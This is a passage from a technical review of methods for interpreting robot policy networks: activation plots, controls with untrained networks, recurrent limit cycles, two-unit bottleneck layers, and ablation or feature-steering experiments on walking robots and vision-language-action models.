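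The policy failed in two ways. The ball tended to get stuck when friction was high and to roll past its gate when friction was low. The overshoots began mainly from the top right of the maze, which surprised the expert who had built the controller. Further training from that starting position removed them within 300 steps, whereas training from random positions took another 10,000 or so. The choice of starting position was based on plots of the ball's path and the test settings, not of the hidden layer.

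He and colleagues then compared the LSTM activations in an overshooting run with those in a run of the retrained policy from the same position and at the same friction. The activations were very similar until just before the overshoot, when several components diverged. They searched all the runs for the same pattern, and the six closest matches were all runs of the original policy that overshot near the same gate. He and colleagues conclude that the pattern contributed to the failure.

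The search is a real test because it could have returned successful runs. But a ball rolling too fast also produces different camera images, which change the activations whether or not the change matters for the next action. The six closest matches also can't be used to calculate a rate of misses or false alarms. The same tool had limited success in finding components that track the ball's position. Two components together identified eight moments near one gate when the ball was in the same place and the sequence of actions was the same, but He and colleagues could not extend the result to the rest of the maze. They also left out the LSTM's cell state, the half of its memory that is not passed directly to the next layer.

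### Order that comes from the inputs

A more basic doubt is whether the order in a plot has anything to do with training. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* is valuable mainly because it tested this. A simulated Kuka industrial arm has to lift an object out of a tray in episodes of 40 actions. Some agents learned directly from camera images. Others received a compact code from a variational autoencoder, a separate network trained to compress and rebuild images, in this case 10,000 images of the arm moving at random. Both kinds of agent have a 64-unit hidden layer just before the outputs. The researchers recorded this layer's activations during three successful episodes, used PCA to reduce them to three dimensions rather than two, and coloured the points by reward.

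The points are coloured by reward, which in this simulator is slightly negative, approaches zero as the gripper nears the object, and jumps to a large positive number on success. For nearly all the points, the colour therefore measures the distance from gripper to object. This distance mostly shrinks during a successful episode, so the colour also tracks time. A smooth colour gradient shows only that the activations change gradually as the gripper approaches the object.

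Like the trained networks, the untrained network with the compact code produced this gradient. It appeared under four ways of drawing the random weights, two of them deliberately unusual. The researchers conclude that this structure was already in the compact code and carried over to the network.

The mathematics of random layers explains why. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to each other, and pass them through a layer with random, normally distributed weights whose units replace negative totals with zero. If we scale the weights so that the activations also have an average squared length of 1, the average squared distance between the two lists of activations is

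$$2 - \frac{2}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

This increases steadily with $\theta$, so the further apart two inputs are, the further apart their activations are. At 10 degrees the inputs are 0.174 apart and the activations about 0.171. At 90 degrees the distances are 1.41 and about 1.17. In a layer of only 64 units, individual distances will scatter around these averages, but the overall arrangement should be preserved. If the compact codes follow a smooth curve as the gripper descends, the activations of a network that has learned nothing will also follow a smooth curve.

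The untrained network that received images lacked the gradient, probably because distances between raw images correspond poorly to distances in the scene. Once the gripper has moved far enough to cover entirely different pixels, moving it further hardly changes how much the new image differs from the first. The gradient in a trained network is therefore evidence of learning only for the image-based agent.

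*Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* argues that a well-organised hidden layer is a prerequisite for learning to act well. When the object was always in the same place, the image-based agent's plot became tidier between episodes 5,000 and 10,000, which is also when the agent began to improve. This timing fits the claim, but the same training could equally well have caused both changes. Order is not enough for skill. The agents with compact codes had ordered plots before any training. Their plots were also ordered when they succeeded almost every time with a fixed object, and when they succeeded in nearly 40% of attempts with a randomly placed one. Someone who saw only the plots could not have ranked these agents by skill. The researchers also judged the order by eye, from at most 120 points per plot.

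Another plot from the study supports a much firmer conclusion. When the image-based agent had to pick up a randomly placed object, all its points fell on the same spot by episode 5,000. The first axis of a PCA fitted to these activations would have shown any variation, so the layer held the same activations at every recorded moment, and the action probabilities, $g(h)$, could not depend on the camera image. The success rate already showed that this agent wasn't learning, and the plot also showed that the fault lay at or before the plotted layer.

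### Loops in recurrent policies

Inputs can also create order over time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained agents to navigate small grid mazes and play video games. Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times, returning to the start after each attempt but keeping its memory so it could use what it had found out. Once an agent had settled on a route, its activations traced a closed loop in a PCA plot. The loops appeared with three recurrent designs and two training methods.

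A path that looks closed in a two-dimensional plot may be open in the full hidden layer. Li and colleagues therefore compared all the hidden-layer activations at the two ends of each loop and found that they differed by only about 0.00001, which rules out the projection as the source of the loop.

But a loop is what we should expect from any policy whose memory fades while its inputs repeat. Suppose that, for a given input $s$, one step of the network brings any two patterns of activation in some region closer by at least a factor $\lambda < 1$:

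$$\lVert f(s, h) - f(s, h') \rVert \le \lambda \lVert h - h' \rVert .$$

After a full cycle of $T$ inputs, the difference between the patterns shrinks to at most $\lambda^T$ of its original size. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $T = 20$, that is about 12%. As long as the activations stay in the region, they converge on a single loop that repeats with the inputs, by a standard theorem about contracting maps. The limit cycles of a walking robot are therefore weak evidence of what its recurrent layer computes.

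An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same point. They started a trained network from 100,000 random patterns of activation and repeatedly fed it one recorded cycle of observations. The activations settled into many different stable loops. Most were "ghost orbits", the researchers' term for loops that would have produced the wrong actions. Only a few isolated groups of loops gave the actions that had led to the recorded observations. A ghost orbit would look as convincing on a plot as a working one, so anyone who finds a loop should check that it yields the right actions.

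The untrained networks in this study had diverging activations instead of stable loops, which suggests that training produced the stability. However, this comparison depends on the size of the random weights. In the simplest recurrent design, where $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U s_t + b)$, the influence of earlier hidden states fades whenever the matrix $W$ shrinks every vector, so an untrained network with small enough weights would also form stable loops.

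Li and colleagues also tested whether similar routes produce similar loops. They described each route by a map of distances from that route, and each loop by its centre in the hidden layer. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of directions, one in the space of routes and one in the hidden layer, along which the two descriptions were most strongly correlated. For trained agents, each of the first ten pairs had a correlation above 0.7. When plotted along the first two pairs of directions, the loops and the routes formed very similar shapes, with short routes in the middle and long ones around the edge.

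For comparison, Li and colleagues constrained a random network to output exactly the same actions as the trained one. Its correlations also stayed high for the first three dimensions and fell sharply only after that. A two-dimensional plot might well have made the random network look equally well organised, because the evidence that training had organised the hidden layer lay beyond the third dimension. The result comes from mazes and games, and Li and colleagues note that their measure of similar behaviour would be hard to compute for a robot arm with many joints.

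### Grouping by action in the last layer

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* plots the last hidden layer of a policy that runs on real hardware. A rotating magnetic field steers two tiny robots, one a coated pollen grain about 20 micrometres across, and the policy chooses the heading. The plotted points group by heading, which the paper describes as consistent with the layer capturing useful information, such as the direction of the target and the shape of the surrounding vessel.

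The grouping needs no such explanation. If the heading is a weighted sum of the last layer, $a = w^\top h + b$, then for any two moments

$$|a - a'| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert .$$

Two moments with headings 90 degrees apart must therefore be at least $90/\lVert w \rVert$ apart in the hidden layer, which is why points of the same colour tend to gather on the plot. The inequality holds for any weights, so it also applies to an untrained network when the points are coloured by that network's own outputs. Headings of 179 and −179 degrees are almost the same direction, but they differ by 358 as numbers, so the hidden layer must place those moments at least $358/\lVert w \rVert$ apart.

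The grouping isn't quite guaranteed, because the layer may vary much more in directions that don't affect the heading. A last-layer plot in which the actions didn't group would be more informative than one in which they did, since it would suggest that the action depends on a small part of what the layer represents.

The microrobot's inputs make the grouping even weaker evidence. The network receives 77 numbers: the positions of the robot and the target, 36 points on the surrounding walls, and the previous heading. The reward penalises changes of heading, which favours new headings close to the previous one. A layer that only passed on the previous heading would therefore produce much the same clusters.

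Colouring the points by the direction of the target, or by the distance to the nearest wall, would test the paper's interpretation more directly. It would be better still to compare moments when the robot chose the same heading for different reasons, such as turning left because the target was on the left or because a wall blocked the direct route. If the two kinds of moment separated on the plot, the layer would contain some information about the reason. An earlier layer is more likely to show this, because the last layer needs to hold only the command. The paper has much better evidence that the policy works, including tests in which it steered both robots past 11 moving obstacles after being trained without them.

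### Controls that would make a plot convincing

An untrained network is an easy control to run, but it has to process the same recorded inputs as the trained one. If it steers the robot, the robot will end up in different situations, and the two networks' plots will differ for that reason alone. Researchers should also draw several sets of random weights, as the object-picking study did, and plot the raw inputs with the same projection. If the sensor readings already form the same groups, the hidden layer may have added nothing.

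Neighbourhood hit can be high just because consecutive moments lie close together on the plot and usually share an action. Suppose a robot records 50 moments a second and changes its action once a second, and each moment's six nearest neighbours on the plot are the three moments before it and the three after. Only moments within three steps of a change have neighbours of another colour, so the neighbourhood hit is 96%. A layer that tracked only the passage of time could produce this result. Shuffling the colours at random among the points would give only about 25% for four equally common actions, so the 96% would look like overwhelming evidence that the layer encodes the action. A fairer test shifts the whole sequence of colours along the recording by several seconds, which keeps the stretches of equal colour intact. Another counts only neighbours from other rollouts.

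Researchers should check any interpretation on whole rollouts that they did not use to form it. Holding out individual time steps is not enough, because the steps just before and after each one are nearly identical to it. Researchers should also train the policy more than once, from different starting weights, because a pattern in one network may be due to the weights it started with.

Comparisons should use successful and failed runs that start from the same conditions, as the maze study did, and focus on the moments before the sensors detect a problem. A robot lying on the floor will have unusual activations because its sensor readings are unusual, which does not help prevent the fall. For claims that a hidden layer organises behaviour, comparison with a random network that produces the same actions is a much stricter test than comparison with an ordinary untrained network.

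The person who interprets the plot should not know the answer in advance. The drone researchers knew which of their three policies was broken before they looked at the maps. They could have given unlabeled maps to someone who had never seen the drone fly and counted how often that person identified the fault.

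## Controllers trained with a two-dimensional layer

A projected plot can hide the one unit that makes a robot brake, because the controller does not use the projection. A built-in two-dimensional layer removes this problem, because every later stage of the controller receives only the two plotted numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$.

Colouring the plane by action therefore shows all of $g$, and a modest grid is enough to calculate the colours. Suppose each unit ranges from 0 to 1 and the action changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved on the plane. With grid points 0.01 apart, every position lies within 0.0071 of a grid point, so 10,201 calculations determine the action everywhere to within $0.0071L$. A grid with the same spacing over 128 units would have more than $10^{256}$ points.

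Only the colours are exact in this sense. Distances depend on how the units are scaled, as they do in PCA, so a wide gap between two clusters does not indicate a safety margin here or in t-SNE.

The plot also leaves out $f$, the half of the network that maps each situation to a point. The argument that a continuous map to a plane must merge some distant states applies to $f$ too. With a two-unit layer, neither the viewer nor the robot can distinguish the merged states, whereas with a post-hoc projection the robot may still act on the difference.

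### A wheeled robot with two hidden units

Consider a wheeled robot with three sensors. They measure how near an obstacle is on the left ($l$), in front ($c$, for centre) and on the right ($r$), from 0 for nothing in range to 1 for contact. The hidden layer and the outputs are

$$h_1 = l - r, \quad h_2 = c, \qquad \text{turn} = 2h_1, \quad \text{speed} = 1 - h_2,$$

where a positive turn is to the right.

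| Situation | $(l, c, r)$ | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Turn | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the left | (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Wall in front | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tight corridor | (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Open sides | (0, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.8 |

Colouring the plane by turn and speed shows a fault at the middle of the top edge, where the robot neither moves nor turns. Suppose that $c$ is 1 minus the distance $d$ to the wall in metres, and that speed is in metres per second. A robot heading straight for the wall then moves at speed $d$, so $d(t) = d(0)\,e^{-t}$. Starting from half a metre away, it is 2.5 centimetres from the wall after three seconds and still moving forward. It never turns away, but it never hits the wall either, so a test that only counted collisions would miss the fault, while the coloured plane shows it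 even if nobody has ever driven the robot at a wall.

The plane can't show that a corridor is hazardous. The layer keeps the difference $l - r$ and discards the sum $l + r$, so the robot drives between two close walls at 0.8, just as it does with open space on both sides. Both situations land on the point (0, 0.2). Someone looking at that point sees "straight ahead at 0.8", which is sensible with open sides, and has no reason to suspect a corridor. Colouring the recorded points by $l + r$ would put two colours on one spot, but only if the recording included a corridor and someone thought to colour the points that way. Two failed side sensors that always read 0 would also put the robot on an ordinary part of the plane.

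A different $f$ could avoid this hazard without a third unit. If $h_2$ is the larger of $c$ and $\min(l, r)$, the corridor moves to (0, 0.9) and the robot slows to 0.1. The corridor now shares a point with the wall in front, which is less harmful because slowing down suits both. A two-unit layer has to merge some situations, so a careful check of $f$ would find the most different sensor readings that land in each region of the plane and test whether they all require the same action.

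This example is also a little too simple. Here $h_1$ is half the turn rate and $h_2$ is 1 minus the speed, so the plane is only a chart of the robot's commands with relabelled axes, and a few if-then rules would describe the robot just as well. Any controller with two outputs can have a two-unit layer without losing capacity, because the layer can hold the outputs themselves. The plot is more informative when $g$ is more complex, for example when two numbers have to determine the movement of many joints.

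### How much two numbers can control

A robot arm with six joints needs six commands at every moment. A smooth $g$ maps the plane to a surface of at most two dimensions in the six-dimensional space of commands. Near any point $h$, a small change $\delta h$ changes the commands by $J\,\delta h$, where $J$ is a six-by-two table of slopes. The rank of $J$ is at most two, so at least four of the six independent directions are unavailable at that point. All six joints can move, but only in fixed combinations. An arm that pushes a plug into a socket may have to correct small errors in three directions of position and three of rotation, which requires all six independent directions of command.

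We could try to fold the surface so tightly that it passes close to every combination of commands. Scale each unit and each command to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the surface comes within $\varepsilon$ of every combination. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which $g$ magnifies a change in the units into a change in any one command. Cut the plane into squares of side $\varepsilon/L$, of which there are about $(L/\varepsilon)^2$. The commands from one square fit in a box of side $\varepsilon$, and everything within $\varepsilon$ of that box fits in a box of side $3\varepsilon$. Together these larger boxes must cover a volume of 1, so

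$$\left(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 (3\varepsilon)^6 \ge 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad L \ge \frac{1}{27\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an accuracy of 1% in every joint, $L$ must be at least about 370. Parts of the coloured plane would then be too finely patterned to read, and slight sensor noise could make the arm jerk.

How much a two-dimensional layer limits a controller depends on the task, and many tasks need fewer dimensions than the number of joints suggests. Walking, for example, mostly repeats one cycle. The surface argument doesn't apply to a robot that picks from a list of actions, because even weighted sums of two units can divide the plane into as many regions as there are actions.

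### Arms steered with a few numbers

The same shortage arises when a person, instead of $f$, controls an assistive robot arm with a joystick. *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019) describes an autoencoder that compresses demonstrated arm movements into a few numbers, $z$, and decodes them back into movements of many joints. The person then sets $z$ with the joystick. A penalty during training keeps the values of $z$ close to a normal distribution, so that a slight tilt of the stick doesn't make the robot suddenly pour out a whole glass of water.

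The simplest decoder uses PCA, which *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) includes among its models. In the notation of *Learning State Conditioned Linear Mappings for Low-Dimensional Control of Robotic Manipulators* (2024), with $z$ for the joystick input, the joint velocities are $\dot q = \Sigma z$, where the columns of $\Sigma$ are the principal components. The joint angles after any movement of the stick are

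$$q(t) = q(0) + \Sigma \int_0^t z(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

With two components, the arm's joint angles therefore always stay in one plane. A curved $g$ is less restrictive over time, because the arm can alternate between two commands whose average lies off the surface.

The usual remedy is to give the decoder the robot's state $s$ as well, so that $a = g(z, s)$. Pressing the stick down can then make the robot pour when the gripper holds a glass and do something else when the gripper is empty. The available directions change as the arm moves, which lets it reach more positions, much as a car can get into a parking space with only a steering wheel and a pedal. But a point on the plane no longer determines the action, so an exact display would need a separate coloured plane for every state, or one that is redrawn as the arm moves.

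In 2024, a group of roboticists used a learned latent space, the compressed space between an encoder and a decoder, to make a real seven-joint Franka Panda arm reach for targets. They trained the network on 2,000 simulated reaching movements. For each new movement, they encoded the arm's starting state and its goal, then moved two latent coordinates from one to the other using a pair of sine-like signals a quarter of a cycle apart. The decoder turned the resulting path into joint positions for an ordinary controller to follow. The path curved like part of a loop because the researchers built that curve into the signals, so it isn't evidence that the network represents reaching as a cycle. They also had to supply the joint angles at the goal, so the network only filled in the movement between two known poses.

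They trained the network four times from different random seeds. The arm reached the same target each time, but the paths in the plane started and ended in different places, so labels from one trained network would have been wrong for the next. They also decoded five points along each axis. From left to right along the horizontal axis, the arm moved first backwards and then forwards, so neither "backwards" nor "forwards" would have been a correct label for the whole axis.

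### A six-legged robot driven by two neurons

The closest thing to a true two-unit layer on a physical robot comes from Thor and Manoonpong (2021), in *Versatile modular neural locomotion control with fast learning*. Their robot, MORF, has six legs and 18 motors. Its base controller starts from two neurons that feed only themselves and each other:

$$o(t+1) = \tanh\!\left(1.01 \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & \sin\varphi \\ -\sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix} o(t)\right), \qquad \varphi = 0.01\pi.$$

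The matrix rotates the pair of outputs by 1.8 degrees at each step, and the factor 1.01 stretches it slightly. The tanh function stops the growth, so the outputs settle into a closed loop that takes about 200 steps. They feed 20 further units, and unit $k$ responds most strongly near its own place $\mu_k$ on the loop:

$$P_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert o - \mu_k \rVert^2}{0.04}\right).$$

Weighted sums of these 20 responses give the target angles for the three joints of a leg, and all six legs use the same trajectories. Training therefore sets only 60 weights, and it converged after 16 minutes of simulated time.

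A plot of $o$ could show this entire controller, including $f$, with arrows for the movement of the point and colours for the joint targets. This is possible because the base controller uses no sensors, so the current point on the plane determines both the joint targets and the next point. Thor and Manoonpong plot the joint angles against time instead. The drawback of using no sensors is that the robot makes the same leg movements on open ground and against a wall.

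To make the robot react, Thor and Manoonpong added modules that change the weighted sums. The target for joint $j$ becomes

$$M_j = \sum_k P_k \left( w_{kj}^{(0)} + \sum_{n=1}^{3} S_n\, w_{kj}^{(n)} \right),$$

where $S_1$ signals an obstacle ahead, $S_2$ the body's tilt and $S_3$ the error in its heading. These signals enter after the two neurons, so the action now depends on five numbers, and a coloured plane is correct only for one setting of the three signals. With the modules, the physical robot crossed a course of obstacles. When the researchers simulated a broken distance sensor and removed the obstacle module, an operator had to steer the robot around an obstacle with a joystick. The abilities that the modules added all depend on information that bypasses the plane.

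### A two-dimensional branch beside the policy

Zhang and colleagues left the main path of their game-playing network at full width and attached a branch to it, with one layer of 128 units and one of two. The branch maps the network's features $h_i$ for each state to a position $y_i$ on the plane. Its training loss resembles that of t-SNE:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\big(1 + \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2/20\big)^{-21/2}}{\sum_{k \neq l}\big(1 + \lVert h_k - h_l\rVert^2/20\big)^{-21/2}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = -\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log q_{ij}.$$

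The same formula with $y$ in place of $h$ gives $q_{ij}$. Unlike t-SNE, the method uses the same fall-off in both spaces, which is meant to keep the relations between distances. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}$, moves eight markers towards the points nearest to them, which divides the plane into eight clusters. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{game}} + c\,\big(500\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}\big), \qquad c = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{recent mean score}}{0.8 \times \text{highest score}},\, 1\right).$$

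The factor $c$ stays small while the agent plays badly, because its features are still disordered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the map becomes chaotic when a policy is far from optimal. This limits the map's use for diagnosis, which people need most when a policy is bad.

They tested the map's stability on the game CoinRun. The t-SNE plot changed drastically when they plotted only half of the nearly 25,000 recorded states, and it also rearranged when they used a new random seed. The states on their own map stayed in place both times. Their map could not have changed in either test, because it is fixed once training ends and the seed affects only the plotting. A demanding test would retrain the agent from a new seed and compare the two maps. When researchers retrained the network for the Panda arm, the arm's paths moved.

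Another comparison suggests that the branch partly creates the clusters it displays. A t-SNE plot of an ordinary agent's features showed no clear clusters, whereas the features of an agent trained with the branch formed many small ones. Zhang and colleagues count this as an improvement and explain that the branch's denser clusters carry over to the features. However, it weakens their claim that game-playing agents form meaningful clusters on their own. The loss suggests a reason, because it splits into two parts:

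$$-\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log q_{ij} = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) - \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

The last term is the entropy of $p$. In t-SNE it is constant because the activations are fixed. Here the features change during training, so if the loss can adjust them, training can also lower the entropy by making $p$ less even, which draws some features together.

People rated the map's clusters favourably, and the map also helped reveal a fault. In the game Ninja, the agent should jump across ledges and touch a mushroom at the far right. In one episode, it went back and forth on a ledge with no mushroom but stayed in the map's cluster for approaching the mushroom. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agent was responding to the wall at the right-hand edge. As evidence about $g$, though, the map is no better than a projection, because the policy still uses the full features. If the policy received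 only $y$, the map would be exact, and the cluster number would add no information because $y$ determines it.

Agents with the branch scored about as well as ordinary ones on easy levels. The policy never had to pass its information through a two-unit layer, so these scores are little evidence of how much performance would drop if it did.

### What a narrow layer costs in practice

The best evidence on how much compression reduces performance comes from robots that first compress their observations and then learn to act on the compressed state alone. In *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, Lange and Riedmiller took a similar approach, using a deep autoencoder to learn policies from images. *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) states that the compressed state should ideally contain all the information the task needs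 and nothing else.

Botteghi, Obbink and colleagues (2020), in *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Reward-shaped Priors*, tested how few dimensions the learned state can have. A simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, had to reach a target by choosing among three actions: forward, left and right. With two or three dimensions the robot struggled to reduce its collisions, and with 100 it learned slowly. With ten dimensions, the researchers used PCA and found four uncorrelated components in four of the five simulated environments. They found five components in the other environment, where an obstacle stood on the best route.

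It would be easy to conclude that two or three numbers are too few for this task. But Botteghi and colleagues also trained a policy on the robot's true position and heading, which are only three numbers, and it quickly reached the best solution. The failure of the learned three-dimensional state therefore probably comes from how they trained $f$. They didn't train it directly to choose good actions. One of its losses,

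$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2} \;\big|\; r_i \neq r_j\big],$$

pushes apart any two states with different rewards $r$, while another keeps successive states close together. Satisfying both may take more room than the task itself. Compression also had a benefit, since a policy trained directly on the raw observations hadn't converged after 1,200 episodes.

The same team's test on a physical robot shows why $f$ needs to be examined separately. When they switched off the lights, the camera images no longer resembled those from training, and the robot turned on the spot until the lights came back on. Even if its state had been two-dimensional, colouring the plane by action would have shown a region where the robot turns, but not that darkness puts the state in that region.

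In *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning*, Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019) found an even larger gap between the number of dimensions a task needs and the number a learned state uses. A simulated robot had to reach a target placed at random in each episode. A policy that received the true positions of the robot and target, four numbers, scored 234.4 out of a possible 250. A policy with a learned state needed at least 50 dimensions to do the task efficiently. Two dimensions might be enough in principle, because the robot could move in four directions and would mainly need to know how far away the target was along each axis.

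Their best method used 200 dimensions. They trained 198 to rebuild the camera image and predict the reward, and the other two to identify which action had led from one state to the next. Those two encoded the robot's position, and in one environment the learned state's correlation with each true coordinate was 0.98. The policy also received the other 198 dimensions, and without them it would have had little information about where the target was. A plot of only the two position dimensions would look like a floor plan with the robot on it, and readers could easily mistake it for a complete picture of what the policy uses.

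None of these studies trained $f$, a two-unit layer and $g$ together on the robot's task. No published study appears to compare the same sensor-driven robot controller with and without a two-unit layer, so how much the layer reduces performance remains unknown. A simple experiment would be to train the controller with layers of 2, 3, 4, 8 and 64 units, using several seeds for each size, and compare the results. The results should list collisions separately from the average score, because a layer that fails to distinguish a rare corridor from open floor might hardly change the average.

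## Experiments that alter the hidden layers

Researchers test whether a robot's activations produce its actions by changing the activations while the network runs and watching what the robot does. This intervention replaces a hidden layer's activations $h$ with an altered list $\tilde h$, so the robot performs $g(\tilde h)$ instead of $g(h)$.

### Removing, pushing and inserting activations

Ablation removes units, usually by setting their activations to zero. If the robot then fails, the policy depended on those units, but not necessarily on information they carried. For example, a unit whose activation is always 5 carries no information about the robot's surroundings, but training adjusted the later layers' weights with that 5 in place, so changing it to zero may disable the robot. Setting each unit to its average activation instead avoids this problem.

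If an ablation changes nothing, the units may be irrelevant, or other units may duplicate them. Suppose two units both measure how near an obstacle is, from 0 to 1, and the robot brakes when their sum exceeds 0.5. It normally brakes at a nearness of 0.25. With either unit removed, it brakes later, at 0.5, but still stops in time. If an experiment counted only collisions, each unit would seem irrelevant when removed alone, even though removing both would leave the robot unable to detect obstacles.

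Pushing adds a step of size $\delta$ along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1, so that $\tilde h = h + \delta v$. On a PCA plot, a push along the first principal component moves the point exactly $\delta$ along the horizontal axis. t-SNE and UMAP plots have no axis that works this way, because the same step across the plot corresponds to different changes to $h$ in different places. If a push changes the action, the policy is sensitive to that direction at that moment. An unchanged action doesn't rule out sensitivity, because the push may have been too small or badly timed.

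Insertion copies activations from run A into run B. If the robot then behaves as it did in A, the copied activations were enough to produce that behaviour. But if the copy covers everything that $g$ receives, the robot performs $g(h^A)$, which is the action from run A by definition. So the result is only informative when the copy leaves out something that could have determined the action instead. If the robot carries on with task B after the insertion, the information that decides the task reaches the output by another route.

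Intervening on a hidden layer while the robot is moving also has indirect effects. An altered action changes the next sensor readings, which also change later activations. A success rate over whole rollouts combines these indirect effects with the direct effect of the intervention.

### Pushing a walking robot's memory

Rush and colleagues trained two recurrent controllers for the simulated ANYmal. Training traced the causes of an error back 4 time steps (80 milliseconds) for one controller and 16 (320 milliseconds) for the other. During training, the robots received random pushes of up to 0.23 times their body weight in each direction. The test applied much harder sideways shoves to 100 simulated robots per setting. The 16-step controller reliably recovered from shoves of about 3.5 times body weight on one side and 3 on the other. The 4-step controller reliably recovered only from shoves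 of up to 2.5 and 1.5 times body weight, and did worse than a network with no memory.

The robust controller had three fixed points, while the fragile one had seven: two attractors, four saddle points, and a marginally stable point, near which small disturbances neither clearly grow nor fade. With the sensor inputs at zero and a command to stand, the robot stood still under the robust controller and stepped in place under the fragile one. Rush and colleagues attribute the stepping to the fragile controller's more complicated arrangement of fixed points.

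That explanation is plausible but rests on one controller of each kind, so the extra fixed points could be an accident of training. Nobody removed a saddle point to see whether the stepping stopped. The layers before the memory also add constants, so the memory still receives input when every sensor reads zero. Rush and colleagues expect both robots would stand still if trained without those constants.

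Rush and colleagues fitted principal components to recordings of walking at 0.8 to 2 metres per second, then pushed the recurrent activations along individual components while the robot walked at 2 metres per second. Pushes along the leading components had the largest effects and disturbed the other components too. The activations returned to their normal cycle in less than half a gait cycle. A push in the direction the activations were already moving shifted the timing of the gait, while the same push at right angles to that movement had almost no effect. A push along the fourth component did little in either case. Rush and colleagues conclude that the activity during walking is structured and low-dimensional, as other researchers had found in primates.

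A simple model explains the effect of timing. Suppose the activations move round a circle of radius $R$ at a steady speed and return to the circle if pushed off it. A small push of size $\delta$ along the circle moves them ahead by an angle of about $\delta/R$. The gait then stays early, because the circle is equally stable everywhere. A push outwards changes only the distance from the centre, which soon returns to $R$. With $R = 10$ and $\delta = 2$, the push along the circle advances the gait by 0.2 radians, about 3% of a cycle.

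The timing shift is better evidence than the loop itself, because any policy with a fading memory would trace a loop while its inputs repeat. If the loop only followed the legs, the effect of pushing the activations would fade as sensor readings brought them back into step with the legs, unless the legs' own timing had changed in the meantime. A lasting shift suggests that the activations help set the pace.

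The fragile controller, by contrast, kept the robot walking when Rush and colleagues set its memory (the recurrent activations) to zero. They take this as a sign that the controller relies more on its sensors. A plot of its memory would therefore be a poor guide to what keeps the robot walking, even if the plot showed a clear pattern.

The same group's 2024 follow-up, *Neural Dynamics of Robust Legged Robots*, combined sideways shoves with the removal of selected units. A unit that only helps with recovery may have no visible effect while the robot walks undisturbed. The researchers found a fast hip reflex that restores the robot's balance, which would not appear in a plot made from undisturbed walking. They used the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs to estimate which sensor signals drive the reflex, and tried many ablations to find the recurrent units on which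 recovery depends.

### Damaged networks and steerable units

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) combined ablation, the removal of parts of a network, with pictures of the activation space. In the intact network, the activations formed a distinct pattern that reflected the stages of an episode. Ablations that strongly distorted this pattern also made the agent fail its task. They argue that researchers should study networks as neuroscientists study brains, by damaging them and testing predictions.

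The distorted pattern may be a result of the failure, because a failing agent encounters different situations. As with an untrained network, a fair comparison would require giving the damaged network the sensor readings recorded from the intact one.

Li, Peng and colleagues introduced Policy Dissection in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022). The method records each unit's activity alongside properties of the robot's movement, such as speed or rate of turn, and matches units to movements by comparing the frequencies at which they vary. A person can then activate a matched unit to produce the movement, without retraining the network. Simulated legged robots trained only to move forward gained several controllable skills this way. In simulated driving, a person who could intervene through these units improved safety in unfamiliar traffic.

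Matching by frequency would be weak evidence by itself, because most units in a walking robot probably vary at the stepping rate. Steering the robot by activating a unit is a stronger test. If the robot turns, the unit can cause turning, but the policy may normally turn by other means. That possibility matters when explaining the robot's own decisions, but not to an operator who only wants to steer it.

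### Changing single features in large robot models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Its layers have thousands of units, and a single unit often takes part in several unrelated functions. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, therefore intervened on features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of feature strengths $z_1, z_2, \dots$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ in the hidden layer. To change one feature by a factor $\alpha$, Jin and colleagues set

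$$\tilde h = h + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, d_i .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature, and setting $\alpha = 1.5$ strengthens it by half. The rest of $h$ stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder does not capture.

That precaution was necessary for OpenVLA, a VLA that chooses each number in an action from 256 possible values. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations of one middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The reconstruction kept 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, fell from 68% to zero. Small errors change which values the model selects, and their effects build up as the arm moves. As with the imaginary braking robot, keeping almost all the variance did not preserve the information the robot needed. The same kind of replacement did little harm to $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA that outputs continuous motions.

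Jin and colleagues chose features using a signal from outside the network, the path of the robot's gripper. They found key moments in that path, grouped similar moments within each task, and ranked features by how sharply their strength spiked, rose or fell at those moments. For comparison, they also removed features that were strong throughout the task and features picked at random. $\pi_{0.5}$ has a vision-language part, which processes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert", which produces the motions.

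| Success after removing one feature | No edit | Changes at key moments | Strong throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
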